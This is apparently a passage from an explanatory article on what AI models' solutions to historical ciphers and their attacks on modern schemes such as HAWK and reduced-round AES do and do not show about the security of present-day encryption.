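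According to IT之家, Church thinks that people could in theory have done the same work, but that it would normally take a lot of time and expertise from several fields. This is close to Weierud's opinion and is probably the fairest description of all three solutions.

### Present-day encryption

We can't conclude anything about the security of present-day encryption from the Sevastopol message. Allied codebreakers were already breaking ADFGVX in 1918, and the model didn't have to break it because the key was in print. Nebel designed ADFGVX for clerks working by hand, to resist opponents who also worked by hand. Banks and messaging apps use ciphers whose designers assumed that an attacker would know the method, own powerful computers and collect enormous amounts of ciphertext. The Enigma and Marmont solutions aren't evidence about present-day encryption either, because codebreakers could defeat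 both types of cipher long before there were language models.

The work on the Marmont letter is separate from the research on Claude and elliptic-curve encryption, a modern method in wide use, and success in one is poor evidence about the other. Press coverage can give a different impression. TechRadar, for example, covered both in the same article.

The evidence that AI models find weaknesses in modern cryptography comes from work on modern schemes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes two attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview produced. One is on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method meant to withstand quantum computers. The other is a new attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and researchers often attack versions with fewer rounds to see how large the safety margin is. According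 to Anthropic, neither attack currently affects any system in use.

*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on the applied cryptography blog Cryptography Engineering, assesses how serious the attack on the HAWK signature scheme is. Nobody has deployed HAWK or adopted it as a standard, though it was fairly far along in the evaluation for a future one. The attack roughly halves HAWK's strength in bits. That is a large loss, because each bit doubles the attacker's work, but the attack still takes exponential time, so it would not let anyone forge signatures on an ordinary computer. It also does not work against Falcon, a related scheme on its way to becoming a standard.

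CryptanalysisBench is a set of tests that its developers released to track how well AI models attack cryptographic schemes, including ones that nobody has deployed yet. In *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, Schneier (2026) called its findings "early results" but "definitely something to watch". Tests like these are a much better guide to the risk AI poses to cryptography than a radio message from 1918.

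Ordinary programming mistakes may be the more immediate danger. Before the work on HAWK and AES, Claude Mythos Preview had found security holes in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that other programs use to encrypt data. Programmers had implemented sound ciphers incorrectly, and an attacker who finds such an error may not have to break the cipher.
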